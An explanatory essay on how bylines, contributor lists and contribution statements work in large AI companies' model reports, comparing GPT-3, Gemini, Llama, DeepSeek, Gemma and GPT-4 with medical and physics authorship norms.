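# Author lists, contribution statements and accountability in large industrial AI model papers

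## What are bylines and contribution statements meant to do?

Companies that build large AI models usually publish documentation for each model they release. A technical report describes the model in the form of a scientific paper, though usually no journal has reviewed it. A model card is a short standard document on what a model is, how its makers tested it and what people should use it for. A system card is longer and covers a released model's risks, the safety tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Some of these documents name thousands of people, while others name only the company.

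Technical reports have the outward form of a scientific paper, including a byline, the line of names under the title. In science, these parts have recognized purposes, although journal editors have been arguing about them for forty years.

A byline gives people credit, which researchers need to get hired and promoted, and tells readers who answers for the work. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, call credit and accountability "inseparable", meaning that nobody should get credit for work unless they could be held to account if it turned out to be wrong. But of 145 American research universities with authorship guidelines online, only 61 connected the two anywhere in the text.

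Accountability means that a person has to explain and justify what they did to others, who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. For a journal article, those others include the journal, which can retract the paper, and the author's employer, which can investigate. They can use the byline to find out whom to ask, but an author is held accountable only if someone does ask.

### The medical editors' rules

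The best-known authorship rules come from medicine and were partly a response to fraud. In the early 1980s two American medical researchers, John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, published many fraudulent papers with the help of "gift" authors, colleagues who had done little or none of the research but let themselves be listed. *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* recounts that some of these colleagues disowned the papers when questions arose. In 1985 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) drew up criteria to stop gift authorship and slow the growth of author lists.

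The current text, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, has four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the paper, or reviewing its intellectual content critically;
3. approving the final version;
4. agreeing to be accountable for all of the work, by ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

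An author should also be able to say which co-author is responsible for each of the other parts. People who meet fewer than four criteria should be thanked in the acknowledgments rather than listed as authors. Raising money, general supervision and language editing do not earn authorship by themselves. A team may not keep someone off the byline by never showing them the draft, because anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to meet the rest.

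ICMJE also lets a large group sign under a collective name, but the group must identify the members who take credit and responsibility as authors. This rule is a respectable precedent for corporate bylines, which name a company or team in place of individual authors.

Researchers often ignore these rules. The review *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled 15 surveys in which 5,111 researchers described what their co-authors had done. By the ICMJE criteria, the rate of honorary authorship was 51%. Some of those authorships were presumably gifts. But all four criteria are compulsory, so someone who collected data for two years and never saw a draft also fails to qualify. The figure may therefore include both people who did too little and people nobody asked to read the paper.

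### Contributors, guarantors and CRediT

By 1997 some editors thought authorship could not be fixed. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, and his colleagues proposed abolishing it and instead listing contributors with a description of what each had done. Each paper would also name at least one guarantor, who would answer for the whole. In *Authorship is dying*, a *BMJ* editorial, Smith (1997) offered to print such lists for researchers who wanted them.

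But Smith and Rennie disagreed about the guarantor. Rennie's guarantors contribute substantially to the study and "organise, oversee, and double check". Smith doubted that one person could double-check a study that combined molecular biology, statistics and economics, and wondered whether the guarantor might simply be whoever hired the researchers, answering for the study as a government minister answers for a department. Rennie's kind of guarantor can explain what went wrong because they checked the work, while Smith's can take the blame and order an inquiry. Only Smith's version looks workable for a project with a thousand contributors.

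Journals found the plan's contributor lists easier to adopt than its guarantors. *The Lancet* introduced contributor lists in 1997 without guarantors. Almost thirty years later, Kiermer and colleagues were still recommending that every team identify at least one person responsible for the integrity of the published work. They accept that expecting every author to take on this responsibility is often unrealistic.

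Contribution statements, which say which person did which work, have become routine in many journals. CRediT, a standard vocabulary of 14 roles for these statements, has existed since 2015. *Beyond authorship* studied how different fields use it, drawing on more than 700,000 articles from just two publishers, Elsevier and PLOS. CRediT describes what people did and does not determine who counts as an author. It also developed around academic work. *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* objects that it has no role for instigating a study, owning the data or marketing the product, all of which matter when a company is behind the research.

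### One paper, three kinds of information

Suppose five people write a paper about a small language model that flags dangerous errors in prescriptions. The byline lists Ruiz, Okafor, Lindqvist, Tan and Mehta, in that order.

A biologist would guess that Ruiz did most of the work and that Mehta runs the laboratory. A mathematician might not guess anything, since authors in mathematics and physics usually appear in alphabetical order, as *How do research faculty in the biosciences evaluate paper authorship criteria?* notes. This list is not alphabetical, so the order presumably means something, but what it means for the three people in the middle is unclear. A CRediT table for the same paper might look like this:

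| CRediT role | What it covers in this paper | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | The idea of checking prescriptions with a language model | Ruiz, Tan |
| Methodology | The training method | Ruiz |
| Software | Code for training and for data processing | Ruiz, Okafor |
| Validation | Checking that the results hold up | Lindqvist |
| Formal analysis | Statistics on the test scores | Lindqvist |
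| Investigation | Running the experiments | Ruiz |
| Resources | Providing the computers | Mehta |
| Data curation | Collecting and cleaning the prescriptions | Okafor |
| Writing – original draft | The first full text | Ruiz |
| Writing – review and editing | Comments and revisions | Ruiz, Lindqvist, Tan, Mehta |
| Visualization | Charts | Ruiz |
| Supervision | Overseeing the project | Mehta |
| Project administration | Schedules and permissions | Mehta |
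| Funding acquisition | The grant | Mehta |

In the acknowledgment, the five authors thank a colleague for comments on a draft, six pharmacists for labelling 4,000 prescriptions, and a foundation for its support.

A reader discovers that 300 of the test prescriptions were also in the training data, which makes the model's scores look too good. A reader with only the byline would write to Ruiz or Mehta. With the table, the reader can see that Okafor prepared the data and Lindqvist checked the results, and write to them instead. If the fault is in the labels, the reader would again find Okafor in the table, and would learn only from the acknowledgment that six unnamed pharmacists made the labels.

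Nobody in any of the three texts has agreed to answer for the whole paper. CRediT has no role for approving the final version or for being accountable, so even a complete table is evidence only on the first two ICMJE criteria. Applied strictly, those two criteria would remove two of the five authors, Okafor and Mehta. Okafor never worked on the text. Mehta obtained the funding, supervised and edited, but did not work on the design or the data. The others should have sent Okafor the draft for comments, which would have been an easy fix. The pharmacists' case is harder because acquiring data can satisfy the first criterion, so arguably they too should have had the chance to become authors.

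In practice, people in that position are often left off author lists. Kiermer, Bibbins-Domingo and Skipper (2026), writing as representatives of PLOS, *JAMA* and *Nature* in *A responsible authorship culture is needed and it is a collective responsibility*, blame a tradition of rewarding only "intellectual contributions" for excluding people who do critical work on data and code. Deciding who qualifies as an author can be a close call even for a small team. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) thank two other people for "discussions, early drafting, and feedback on the manuscript" in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a machine-learning paper with eleven authors. If that was all the two did, ICMJE would also put them in the acknowledgments.

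### Bylines with thousands of names

Particle physicists have long accepted that not everyone on a byline worked on the paper. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. The names and their institutions took up 24 of its 33 pages. *Against Authorship*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, says it would be "a substantial achievement" for researchers in this field to read all of their own papers.

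Membership rules determine who appears on such a list. A newcomer to ATLAS takes about a year to qualify for authorship, and in that time must do a fixed amount of technical work for the experiment, such as calibrating part of the detector or maintaining shared software. After that, the newcomer's name goes on the collaboration's papers, in alphabetical order, whether or not they worked on the analysis.

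A much smaller team does the analysis. An editorial board drawn from the rest of the collaboration questions the team's work. Every member of the collaboration then gets the draft and time to comment, and the leadership approves the paper before it goes to a journal.

A name on an ATLAS paper means that the person helped make the experiment possible and had a chance to object. It does not mean that they did any of the analysis, and many signatories would fail ICMJE's second criterion. Readers learn almost nothing about who did what, but they know that the collaboration takes collective responsibility for the result and that people able to find mistakes had time to look for them. Without the rules and the review, readers would learn very little from the same 5,154 names.

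### What readers get from the statements

Contribution statements are meant to clarify what author order leaves vague, but the evidence that they do is mixed. The economists Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors, who deal with journals on behalf of a paper's team. According to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* (2017), respondents found the statements helpful for learning what skills each person brought. They still looked at the order of names to judge who did how much and who deserved most of the credit. Only a minority found the statements more useful than the order.

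That may be a reasonable reaction to what the statements contain. Sauermann and Haeussler also compared the two on more than 12,000 published articles and found that they often did not match. The statements described types of work but gave little information about effort, which is especially a problem when several people share a role, as Ruiz and Okafor share "software" in the invented paper. They also gave little information about how much a contribution mattered to the result. Of ten prominent journals, two offered a standard template and one required authors to specify levels of contribution. Junior researchers cared more about the statements than senior ones did, perhaps because senior researchers already benefit enough from author order.

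Assraf and Fire (2025), in *Behind the Byline*, turned the statements themselves into data. They took 403,000 articles from PLOS One and Nature and wrote a program that sorted each free-text statement into the CRediT roles, first by keywords and then, where these failed, by similarity of meaning to example sentences. On 100 articles that they checked by hand it assigned about 94% of tasks correctly. For each article they then divided the number of roles held by the busiest author by the number held by the least busy. The average ratio was 2.28 for two authors, 3.28 for five, 4.13 for ten and 4.73 for twenty. (In the invented paper Ruiz has seven roles and Okafor and Tan have two each, a ratio of 3.5.)

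Larger teams, then, have a busier core and a thinner edge. The straight line that Assraf and Fire fitted to the data is

ratio = 3.000 + 0.082 × number of authors

but it cannot run on to the sizes that occur in physics or in AI companies. With 14 roles in the list, and at least one for everybody counted, no ratio can exceed 14, and the line gets there at about 134 authors. Beyond that point CRediT has no way to register a wider gap.

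The count also measures roles, not hours. Mehta, with five roles, outscores Okafor, with two, even if Okafor spent a year on the data and Mehta spent a few afternoons on the project. This probably hurts engineers most. Software made up only 2% of the contributions in the sample, compared with 16% for reviewing and editing text. CRediT also has a single "software" role for everything from fixing a plotting script to building the entire system, which gives little detail about contributions in a field where most of the work is code.

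People may not report their contributions accurately. In *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) inferred who wrote what without relying on self-reports. They examined the source files of 1.6 million papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system. Co-authors often leave personal commands in these files that reveal who wrote which passage. Some authors mainly wrote conceptual sections such as the introduction, and others mainly wrote technical ones such as the methods. Checked against self-reported statements, the method had a precision of 0.87, so the statements seem broadly honest, at least about writing. The files don't show who worked on code, data or testing.

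### What machine-learning conferences ask for

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which ask for far less information about who did what than medical journals do. None of the three big general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, required a contribution statement in its 2025 rules, though ICLR's template offered an optional section for one. NeurIPS rejected papers submitted without a long checklist. It included questions about limitations, computing power and, where a study had employed crowd workers, their instructions and pay, but none about how the authors had divided the work.

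In *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research*, Kann, Dudy and McCarthy (2022) proposed requiring a contribution statement on every natural language processing (NLP) paper, a practice they described as common in other fields but "very rare in NLP". Between 2000 and 2021, the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.25 to 4.65 at ACL and from 1.97 to 4.49 at EMNLP, the field's two leading conferences. They argue that readers know roughly who did what when a byline lists a student and an adviser, but can't tell when it lists five people, and that adding people who did next to nothing devalues the middle authors who did a lot. They also wanted teams to agree on roles, and possibly on the order of names, at the start of a project.

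They also saw a drawback: a statement about the paper can hide work left out of it. For a large model, that could include a great deal, such as failed training runs and discarded data. Still, a conference could enforce such a rule by rejecting papers. A company that posts a technical report on its own website has no editor to satisfy and decides for itself whom to name and for what.

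## How do AI companies list the people behind a large model?

OpenAI's 2020 paper on a large language model listed 31 authors and described their contributions. In 2025 Google credited 3,295 people for one family of models. The lists grew much longer in those five years, but most of the newer ones give less information about each person, and some companies' documents name nobody.

The leaked test questions in the invented prescription paper are a practical example for comparing how AI companies list contributors. Companies that train models on web text have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the web contains copies of many benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. A reader who suspects a leak wants to know who prepared the data and who checked it.

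### Authors with described tasks

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has an ordinary byline and a contribution statement organized by task. Scott Gray wrote fast code for the graphics chips used to train the model. Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell ran the evaluations with human participants, and Ariel Herbert-Voss analysed how people might misuse the model. Dario Amodei designed and led the research.

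"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, credits Ben Mann and Alec Radford with collecting and filtering the training data and studying its overlap with the benchmarks. It also reports that a bug in the filtering left some test material in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. Mann and Radford may not have been at fault, but because the paper lists their roles, readers with questions about the bug know whom to ask first.

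The statement also shows that only ten of the 31 authors wrote the paper. Under the ICMJE rules, the other 21 would have had to review the draft critically to count as authors.

Google used a similar format in April 2022 for PaLM, a larger model. The paper's byline lists 67 authors, and an appendix covers their contributions and the order of their names. So the format could work for twice as many people.

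### Ranks instead of tasks

Google changed its format with *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models. It has a corporate byline, "Gemini Team, Google", and a footnote that sends readers to a list of well over 1,000 people at the end. The list sorts them into ranks, which Google defines:

- A lead was responsible for a sub-team throughout the project.
- A core contributor is an "individual that had significant impact throughout the project".
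- A contributor "had contributions to the project and was partially involved with the effort".

A few people at the top have further titles, such as program lead for those who handled the organisation, or overall technical lead.

The leads are the informative part of the list because each has an area. Jilin Chen led safety, for example, and Amelia Glaese led human data. There are 34 leads for the model and dozens more for the Gemini app. They are the closest on the list to Rennie's guarantors, but each was responsible for a team, and nobody has promised to answer for the accuracy of the text.

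After training, the Gemini team searched for leaked test data, found some problems, and decided not to report results on a benchmark called LAMBADA. A reader could take questions about this to the three people who led the data work (Andrew Dai, Anja Hauth and Katie Millican) or the two who led evaluation (Angeliki Lazaridou and Orhan Firat), but the report's contributor list does not show who ran the search. The only contact address in the report is a shared mailbox.

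For people below the leads, the lists give only a name and a rank. Google says that contributions within each role are equal and that it lists the names in "a randomized order", so a name's position within a role doesn't indicate how much that person contributed.

The list doesn't show whether a given core contributor worked on code, data, testing or schedules, which is a disadvantage for the people on it. For example, the team developed new techniques for catching chips that silently corrupt calculations, a problem that would otherwise have disrupted training every week or two. Whoever did this could reasonably want other people to know, but a future employer can't find out from the list.

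It is also hard to believe that several hundred people contributed equally. The core contributors include Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, and Aakanksha Chowdhery, who is listed first on the PaLM paper. According to the report, they contributed as much as every engineer in that rank. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, appears only in the acknowledgments. Calling everyone equal spares Google from ranking hundreds of colleagues, which is probably a large part of its appeal.

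In the acknowledgments, Google thanks nine people, including Chowdhery, for leading the preparation of the report. Under the ICMJE rules used in medicine, that work counts towards authorship. All nine also appear on the main list, but for their other work. Google's definitions of the ranks do not require anyone to read or approve the draft, whereas every member of the ATLAS collaboration gets the chance to object.

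Cosmo Du and Abe Ittycheriah each appear among both the leads and the contributors, and Olcan Sercinoglu appears both as a lead and in the acknowledgments. Unless these are different people with the same names, counting the entries slightly overstates the number of people.

### Ranks by time

Meta handled ranks differently in its July 2023 paper on Llama 2, which still had 68 authors in the byline. The 58 names in the middle are in almost perfect alphabetical order, so readers could learn something only from the positions of the first three and last seven, which fall outside that order.

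*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) had a corporate byline and an appendix with more than 500 names in two ranks. Core contributors had worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's duration, and contributors for at least one fifth. Within each rank, Meta listed people alphabetically by first name.

Someone with access to the staff records could check whether this rule was followed, which is an advantage over Google's "significant impact" criterion. Its weakness is that an engineer who fixed a crucial fault in three weeks would not qualify as a core contributor, while someone who spent a year on a part of the project that came to nothing would. Readers can also learn even less about who did what from this list than from the Gemini list, because it doesn't name leads for particular areas. A reader with a question about leaked test data would find more than 500 names and no indication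 of which of those people worked on data.

### Two Google lists from 2026

By July 2026 Google had dropped job titles from one of its main model reports. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a family of models that anyone can download. Its byline is "Gemma Team, Google DeepMind", and it lists 76 core contributors and about 245 contributors at the end, in alphabetical order. The report does not identify leads or areas of work, define the two ranks, or explain why there are only two.

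The Gemma team filtered benchmark questions out of its training data and worked with Google's internal safety teams, but readers can't tell from the author list who did this work. The Gemini list identifies a safety lead, while the Gemma list doesn't distinguish safety researchers from everyone else.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was 78th of 80 authors on its 2021 paper about the Gopher model, among the senior people at the end of the byline. He was a program lead for the first Gemini models. The Gemma 4 list names him as a contributor, alphabetically between Jitendra Harlalka and Anja Hauth, who had been one of the three data leads for Gemini. Hassabis may have done less for Gemma than for Gemini, but readers can't tell from the change in his listing because the format changed too.

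Google had published a much more informative list three months earlier. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model for medical text and images, and credits 42 people: two technical leads, 19 core contributors, nine contributors, six "sponsors" and six leads. It marks two of the 42 as joint first authors and one as last author, as a medical journal might. These three people, Andrew Sellergren, Chufan Gao and Daniel Golden, are also the corresponding authors, so readers can send questions to them instead of a shared mailbox.

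The report does not define "sponsor". In companies, the word usually means a senior manager who backs a project and finds the money for it. If the six sponsors did only that, they would belong in the acknowledgments under ICMJE's criteria. Two of them, Joelle Barral and Tris Warkentin, are also on the Gemma 4 list, where they appear simply as contributors because that list has no other category for them.

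The MedGemma report was also drafted partly with Gemini models, and it states that its authors "take full responsibility for the content". This comes close to the fourth ICMJE criterion, and Google's definitions of the Gemini ranks contain nothing similar. A footnote calls the list of contributors the "full author list", so all 42 people on it, including the sponsors, have formally accepted responsibility, though this doesn't show that they all read the draft.

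MedGemma is a small project, which probably explains most of the difference. But Google could still have stated in a few words what each of Gemma 4's 76 core contributors worked on, as it did for the leads of Gemini.

### Departments, and people who have left

The Chinese company DeepSeek sorts people by department. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 has a corporate byline and an appendix that lists about 200 names under three headings: research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. The names under each heading are in alphabetical order by first name.

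This format gives some credit to people whom other companies leave out, including the annotators who labelled data. It is less helpful about technical work, because one heading covers everyone from the programmers who made training faster to the people who ran the tests. Our reader with a question about leaked data would have to start with the entire research and engineering list.

DeepSeek also puts an asterisk next to anyone who has since left the team. In 2026, a South Korean developer similarly used an asterisk to mark people whose affiliation had changed since they did the work. They made up ten of the 60 people listed in its report.

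The asterisk matters for accountability because it shows that the person who knows why a decision was made may have left the company. A company can order an employee to explain a decision, and can discipline them if the explanation is bad, but it has much less power over someone who now works elsewhere. The asterisk also shows that the person kept their credit after leaving.

People listed on a model's paper can soon be working elsewhere, as happened with GPT-3. In December 2022 Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, published a paper on a training method called Constitutional AI. Seven of its 51 authors had also been listed on the GPT-3 paper, including Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 research, and Ben Mann, one of the two people a reader would ask about the overlap between GPT-3's training data and the benchmarks.

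### Documents without names

That Anthropic paper named 51 people, but the company has credited individuals much less in documents about its own models. The model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, gives Anthropic as the only author and has no list of contributors. The same is true of the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. The model card for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025, also gives only the company as author and has no list of contributors.

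Whether a company credits individuals seems to depend partly on the kind of document. A research paper, even one from a company, follows the scientific custom of naming authors, who will want to cite it when they apply for their next job. Model cards have no such tradition. The Gemini 2.5 technical report credits thousands of people, while Google's model cards for the same models credit none.

If a document is unsigned, a reader with a question about leaked test data can only ask the company. That isn't necessarily worse than a list of 321 names without roles. An unsigned document at least makes it clear that the company has to answer, whereas a long list can suggest that individuals have accepted responsibility when they only worked on the project. But an unsigned document is clearly worse for the people who did the work, because they get no public credit.

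The table sets the formats side by side.

| Model | Date | Names | Order | Roles stated | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31 | Not alphabetical | Tasks of each person | The 31 authors |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 67 | Explained in an appendix | Contributions in an appendix | The 67 authors |
| Gemini 1 | December 2023, later revised | Well over 1,000 | Random within each rank | Areas for leads, ranks for the others | Gemini Team, Google |
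| Claude 3 | March 2024 | None | None | None | Anthropic |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | More than 500 | Alphabetical by first name | Two ranks, by time on the project | Llama Team, Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | About 200 | Alphabetical by first name | Departments | DeepSeek-AI |
| MedGemma 1.5 | April 2026 | 42 | By group, with first and last authors marked | Five groups, undefined | Google Research and Google DeepMind |
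| Gemma 4 | July 2026 | About 321 | Alphabetical by surname | Two ranks, undefined | Gemma Team, Google DeepMind |

### The message in the Gemini 2.5 list

The longest list belongs to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report that also has the byline "Gemini Team, Google". In July 2025 the technology site Ars Technica reported that it had 3,295 authors. The article, by Edwards (2025), in *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*, also described a discovery by David Ha, a machine-learning researcher. The first initials of the first 43 people spell out "GEMINI MODELS CAN THINK AND GET BACK TO YOU IN A FLASH". (Flash is the name of one of the models.)

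The first letters of the first 43 authors' names spell a message. It starts with "Gemini", from Gheorghe Comanici, Eric Bieber, Mike Schaekermann, Ice Pasupat, Noveen Sachdeva and Inderjit Dhillon. Even if each letter had a one-in-ten chance of fitting, the odds against all 43 fitting by chance would be 10^43 to one, so somebody must have filled those places by first letter. The other 3,252 names could still be in random order.

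The joke is harmless and clever, but it affects credit. Researchers usually cite a long paper by its first author, and some now cite this one as "Comanici et al." Comanici may have done more for Gemini 2.5 than anyone else, but the order of names is no evidence of that, because the joke required a first author whose first name began with G. A random order, like the one Google described for the first Gemini report, would also put someone first for no good reason, but everyone in the same rank would have an equal chance.

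Readers of Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*, which reposted part of the article, suggested reasons for listing so many people. One thought that everybody wants to be on a paper that will collect a lot of citations. Another suggested that it was easier to write down the whole department than to work out who had really prepared the training data and who had made the coffee. These are guesses by strangers on a web forum, but the second fits what the longer lists look like, and describing what 3,295 people did would be a large project in itself.

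The number isn't a record, either. Edwards points to a 2021 paper by two groups of surgical researchers, with 15,025 authors from 116 countries.

### How fast have the lists grown?

The bibliography of *Gemini* gives the full author lists of many older papers, so readers can track how companies' lists changed over time. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper had six authors in 2019, GPT-3 had 31 in 2020, and a 2021 paper on models that write code had 58. Meta listed 14 authors for the first LLaMA model in February 2023, 68 for Llama 2 that July, and more than 500 for Llama 3 a year later. Google's lists grew about fiftyfold between PaLM and Gemini 2.5.

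Some of this growth reflects bigger projects, since the later models handle images and sound as well as text and take far more computers to train. But companies also started to credit more kinds of work. Google describes the first Gemini project as a company-wide effort, with people from its research laboratories, cloud business and Assistant team, and the leads include people in charge of product, operations and programme management. The lists alone don't show how much of the growth comes from extra work and how much from a broader idea of who deserves a mention.

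Teams have grown in ordinary AI research too, though by much less. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) counted authors on AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and used a language model to sort the papers by the authors' institutions. Papers with only industry authors had an average of 4.63 authors in 2021 and 7.73 in 2025. The average for papers with only academic authors rose from 3.84 to 4.77 over the same period.

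These figures are incomplete. For 2025, the method could not identify the institutions behind 16,462 of the 44,832 papers, or 37%. To correct for this, Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of the unidentified papers from each year by hand and divided up the rest in the same proportions. In the corrected figures, the industry average rises from 4.48 authors per paper in 2021 to 6.95 in 2025, an increase of 55% instead of 67%.

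The correction is rough. The adjusted totals imply that only four of the 50 papers they checked for 2025 came from industry alone, and their treatment of more than 1,300 others depends on those four. The procedure also gives the reassigned papers the average team size of all unidentified papers, 5.42, even if the industry teams among them were larger or smaller. Among identified papers, companies have larger teams than universities. If the same is true of unidentified papers, 6.95 is too low. The true figure for 2025 could well lie between the two estimates.

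A few papers with very long author lists can also distort an average. The uncorrected industry average rose from 5.75 authors per paper in 2023 to 8.04 in 2024, and its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the average is) nearly tripled, from 0.28 to 0.78. Some such papers probably entered the data that year. The small drop to 7.73 in 2025 is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that teams have stopped growing.

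These figures, however, cannot include the full Gemini 2.5 author list. That paper's 3,295 authors alone would have pushed the standard error for all papers in 2025 above 0.07, and Maganur and Kejriwal report 0.04. The average therefore describes companies' everyday research papers, most of which have a handful of authors and could easily include a contribution statement. It is very weak evidence about reports on the largest models.

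### Who still names people?

Among the big American developers, Google was still publishing long lists of names in mid-2026, including one for Gemma 4. Meta's practice had become less consistent by then. Its Llama 3 paper credited more than 500 people, but it released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card and no comparable paper.

Chinese companies have also kept naming people. The bibliography of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* cites DeepSeek's June 2026 paper on DeepSeek-V4 under individual names, which again appear to be in alphabetical order by first name. Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 report had 60 named authors, but the Gemma bibliography cites a newer Alibaba report, on Qwen3.5-Omni, only under the Qwen team's name.

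That does not prove that Alibaba has stopped naming people, because the same bibliography credits Gemini 2.5 to the "Gemini Team" and omits all 3,295 names. Contributors may dislike this side effect of corporate bylines. Their names appear at the back of the report, but other researchers will often cite only the team.

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold names, since competitors can use a list of the people who built a successful model to recruit them. One commenter on Slashdot recalled that software in the 1980s had credits pages until companies began poaching each other's programmers. That is only one person's memory, and fear of poaching can't explain why Google published 3,295 names while companies were competing fiercely for AI researchers. A list that long, with no indication of who did the important work, may not help recruiters much.

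OpenAI described its authors' work carefully in 2020 but changed its format in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report has the company's name as its byline and a long list of contributors at the back, sorted by area of work.

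## What does GPT-4's list of contributors tell a reader?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has one of the most detailed contributor lists that any company has published for a large model, but it withholds almost everything about how OpenAI built the model. That makes it a good test of how much a reader can learn from names and tasks alone.

A footnote on the first page asks readers to cite the report as "OpenAI (2023)" and sends them to the back for the contribution statements. There, OpenAI divides the work into six areas:

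- pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text;
- long context, meaning the ability to handle long documents;
- vision;
- reinforcement learning and alignment, the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests;
- evaluation and analysis;
- deployment.

Each area starts with its core contributors, each with a short job description. Christopher Berner, for example, was "supercomputing lead". Alphabetical lists of the people who worked on particular tasks come next. Twenty-four people did "training run babysitting", which presumably meant watching the pretraining run day and night and fixing whatever broke. Other tasks have only one name, such as Sarah Shoker's for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) on weapons proliferation, humanitarian law and national security.

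An "additional contributions" section follows the six areas, with lists for legal, communications, security, finance and other staff. It credits David Farhi alone with "authorship & credit attribution", so a reader knows whom to ask about the list.

The list has 61 tasks, 52 in the six areas and nine under additional contributions, compared with 14 roles in CRediT. It names 279 different people, once a few variant spellings are merged, and 85 of them have a job description. The list has some small mistakes. For instance, Daniel Kokotajlo and Shyamal Anadkat each appear twice among the employees who tried to break the model.

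OpenAI calls all of these lists "author lists", including those for lawyers and finance staff. Only 29 people appear under "blog post & paper content", which presumably covers writing the report. As with GPT-3, most of the people credited don't seem to have worked on the text.

The citation requested for the GPT-4 report, "OpenAI (2023)", names none of the contributors. It also doesn't uniquely identify the report, because OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), a credits page for the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, requests the same citation.

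### Who sourced the training data?

GPT-4's list of contributors shows who led the data work for pretraining. Among the core contributors, Qiming Yuan was "dataset sourcing and processing lead", and Wojciech Zaremba managed the dataset team. Nick Ryder and Alex Paino were lead and vice lead for "architecture & data". Further down, the task list headed "Data" has 36 names, including these four.

The answer is clear only for the people at the top. The list doesn't show which of the 36 people collected web pages, which removed duplicates and which decided what to leave out. Two of them, Che Chang and Sheila Dunning, are also on the legal list. OpenAI licensed some of its data from other companies, so they may have worked on those contracts, but this is a guess.

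Other areas had their own data leads, including David Mély for vision. Sarah Yoo managed operations for "human data", the examples that people write or rate for the later stages of training. The list includes the managers of that work but has no heading for the people who wrote or rated the examples.

A paper's methods section would ordinarily explain what Yuan's team did, but in the GPT-4 report OpenAI says only that it used publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from third parties.

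### Who checked for leaked test questions?

Eight people are listed under "contamination investigations", a task in the evaluation and analysis section. The term usually means searching training data for test questions.

Three of the eight people credited with contamination investigations (Roger Jiang, Alex Paino and Qiming Yuan) are also among the 36 who worked on the pretraining data, and two of those three led that work. They knew the data best, which helps in finding contamination, but they were also checking for their own mistakes. The other five (Jack Rae, Adrien Ecoffet, Scott Mayer McKinney, Ingmar Kanitscheider and Giambattista Parascandolo) had less reason to overlook problems in the dataset. For GPT-3, OpenAI credited Mann and Radford with both preparing the data and studying the overlap, so GPT-4's arrangement looks somewhat more independent. How independent it was depends on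 how the eight divided the work, which the list doesn't show.

The report describes some of what they found:

- The model had seen a minority of the questions in the human exams that OpenAI used as tests, such as the bar exam. OpenAI scored each exam again without those questions and reported the lower result.
- Parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had got into the training data by mistake, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results.
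- OpenAI had deliberately trained on part of the training set that comes with GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics.
- It had not checked the data from the later stages of training for questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

Together, the list and the report show who did the checking, how they corrected the exam scores and where they didn't look. They don't show how BIG-bench got into the training data, because OpenAI doesn't describe how it built the dataset. Yuan could presumably explain, but the report's only contact address is a shared mailbox.

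### Who ran the safety evaluations?

Tyna Eloundou and Kai Xiao were "safety evaluations co-leads". The list for "safety and policy evaluations" has 24 names. Some specialised work had separate leads, including Shengli Hu for the safety of the vision features and Michael Lampe for privacy.

Thirteen of the 24 evaluators, including both co-leads, also appear under "model safety" in the area for reinforcement learning and alignment. That list appears to cover the people who trained the model to behave safely. If so, more than half of the people who tested GPT-4's safety had also worked on making it safe. That experience can improve the tests, since someone who has spent months training a model to refuse dangerous requests will have good ideas about where it might still fail. But it also gave them a stake in the result, and a reader should know that. OpenAI deserves some credit for making the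 overlap visible. Nobody outside the company could have found it in a list like Gemini's, where most people have only a rank.

OpenAI also engaged "over 50" outside experts to attack the model. Lama Ahmad led that programme. The acknowledgments thank 41 of them by name, so about ten or more are not named, perhaps because they preferred not to be listed. OpenAI adds that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies".

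This disclaimer is sensible because readers might otherwise assume that all 41 named experts supported the model's release. In one example in the report, an expert asked an early version of GPT-4 for help with making a dangerous chemical and got instructions, while the released version refused. Someone who finds a problem like that has helped to make the model safer, but may still think that the company should not release it.

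Readers could also take the listing of OpenAI's own staff as a sign that they approved of the results, and the report has no disclaimer about staff. A name under "safety and policy evaluations" shows that the person worked on the tests, but not whether they thought the results were good enough.

### Who decided to release the model?

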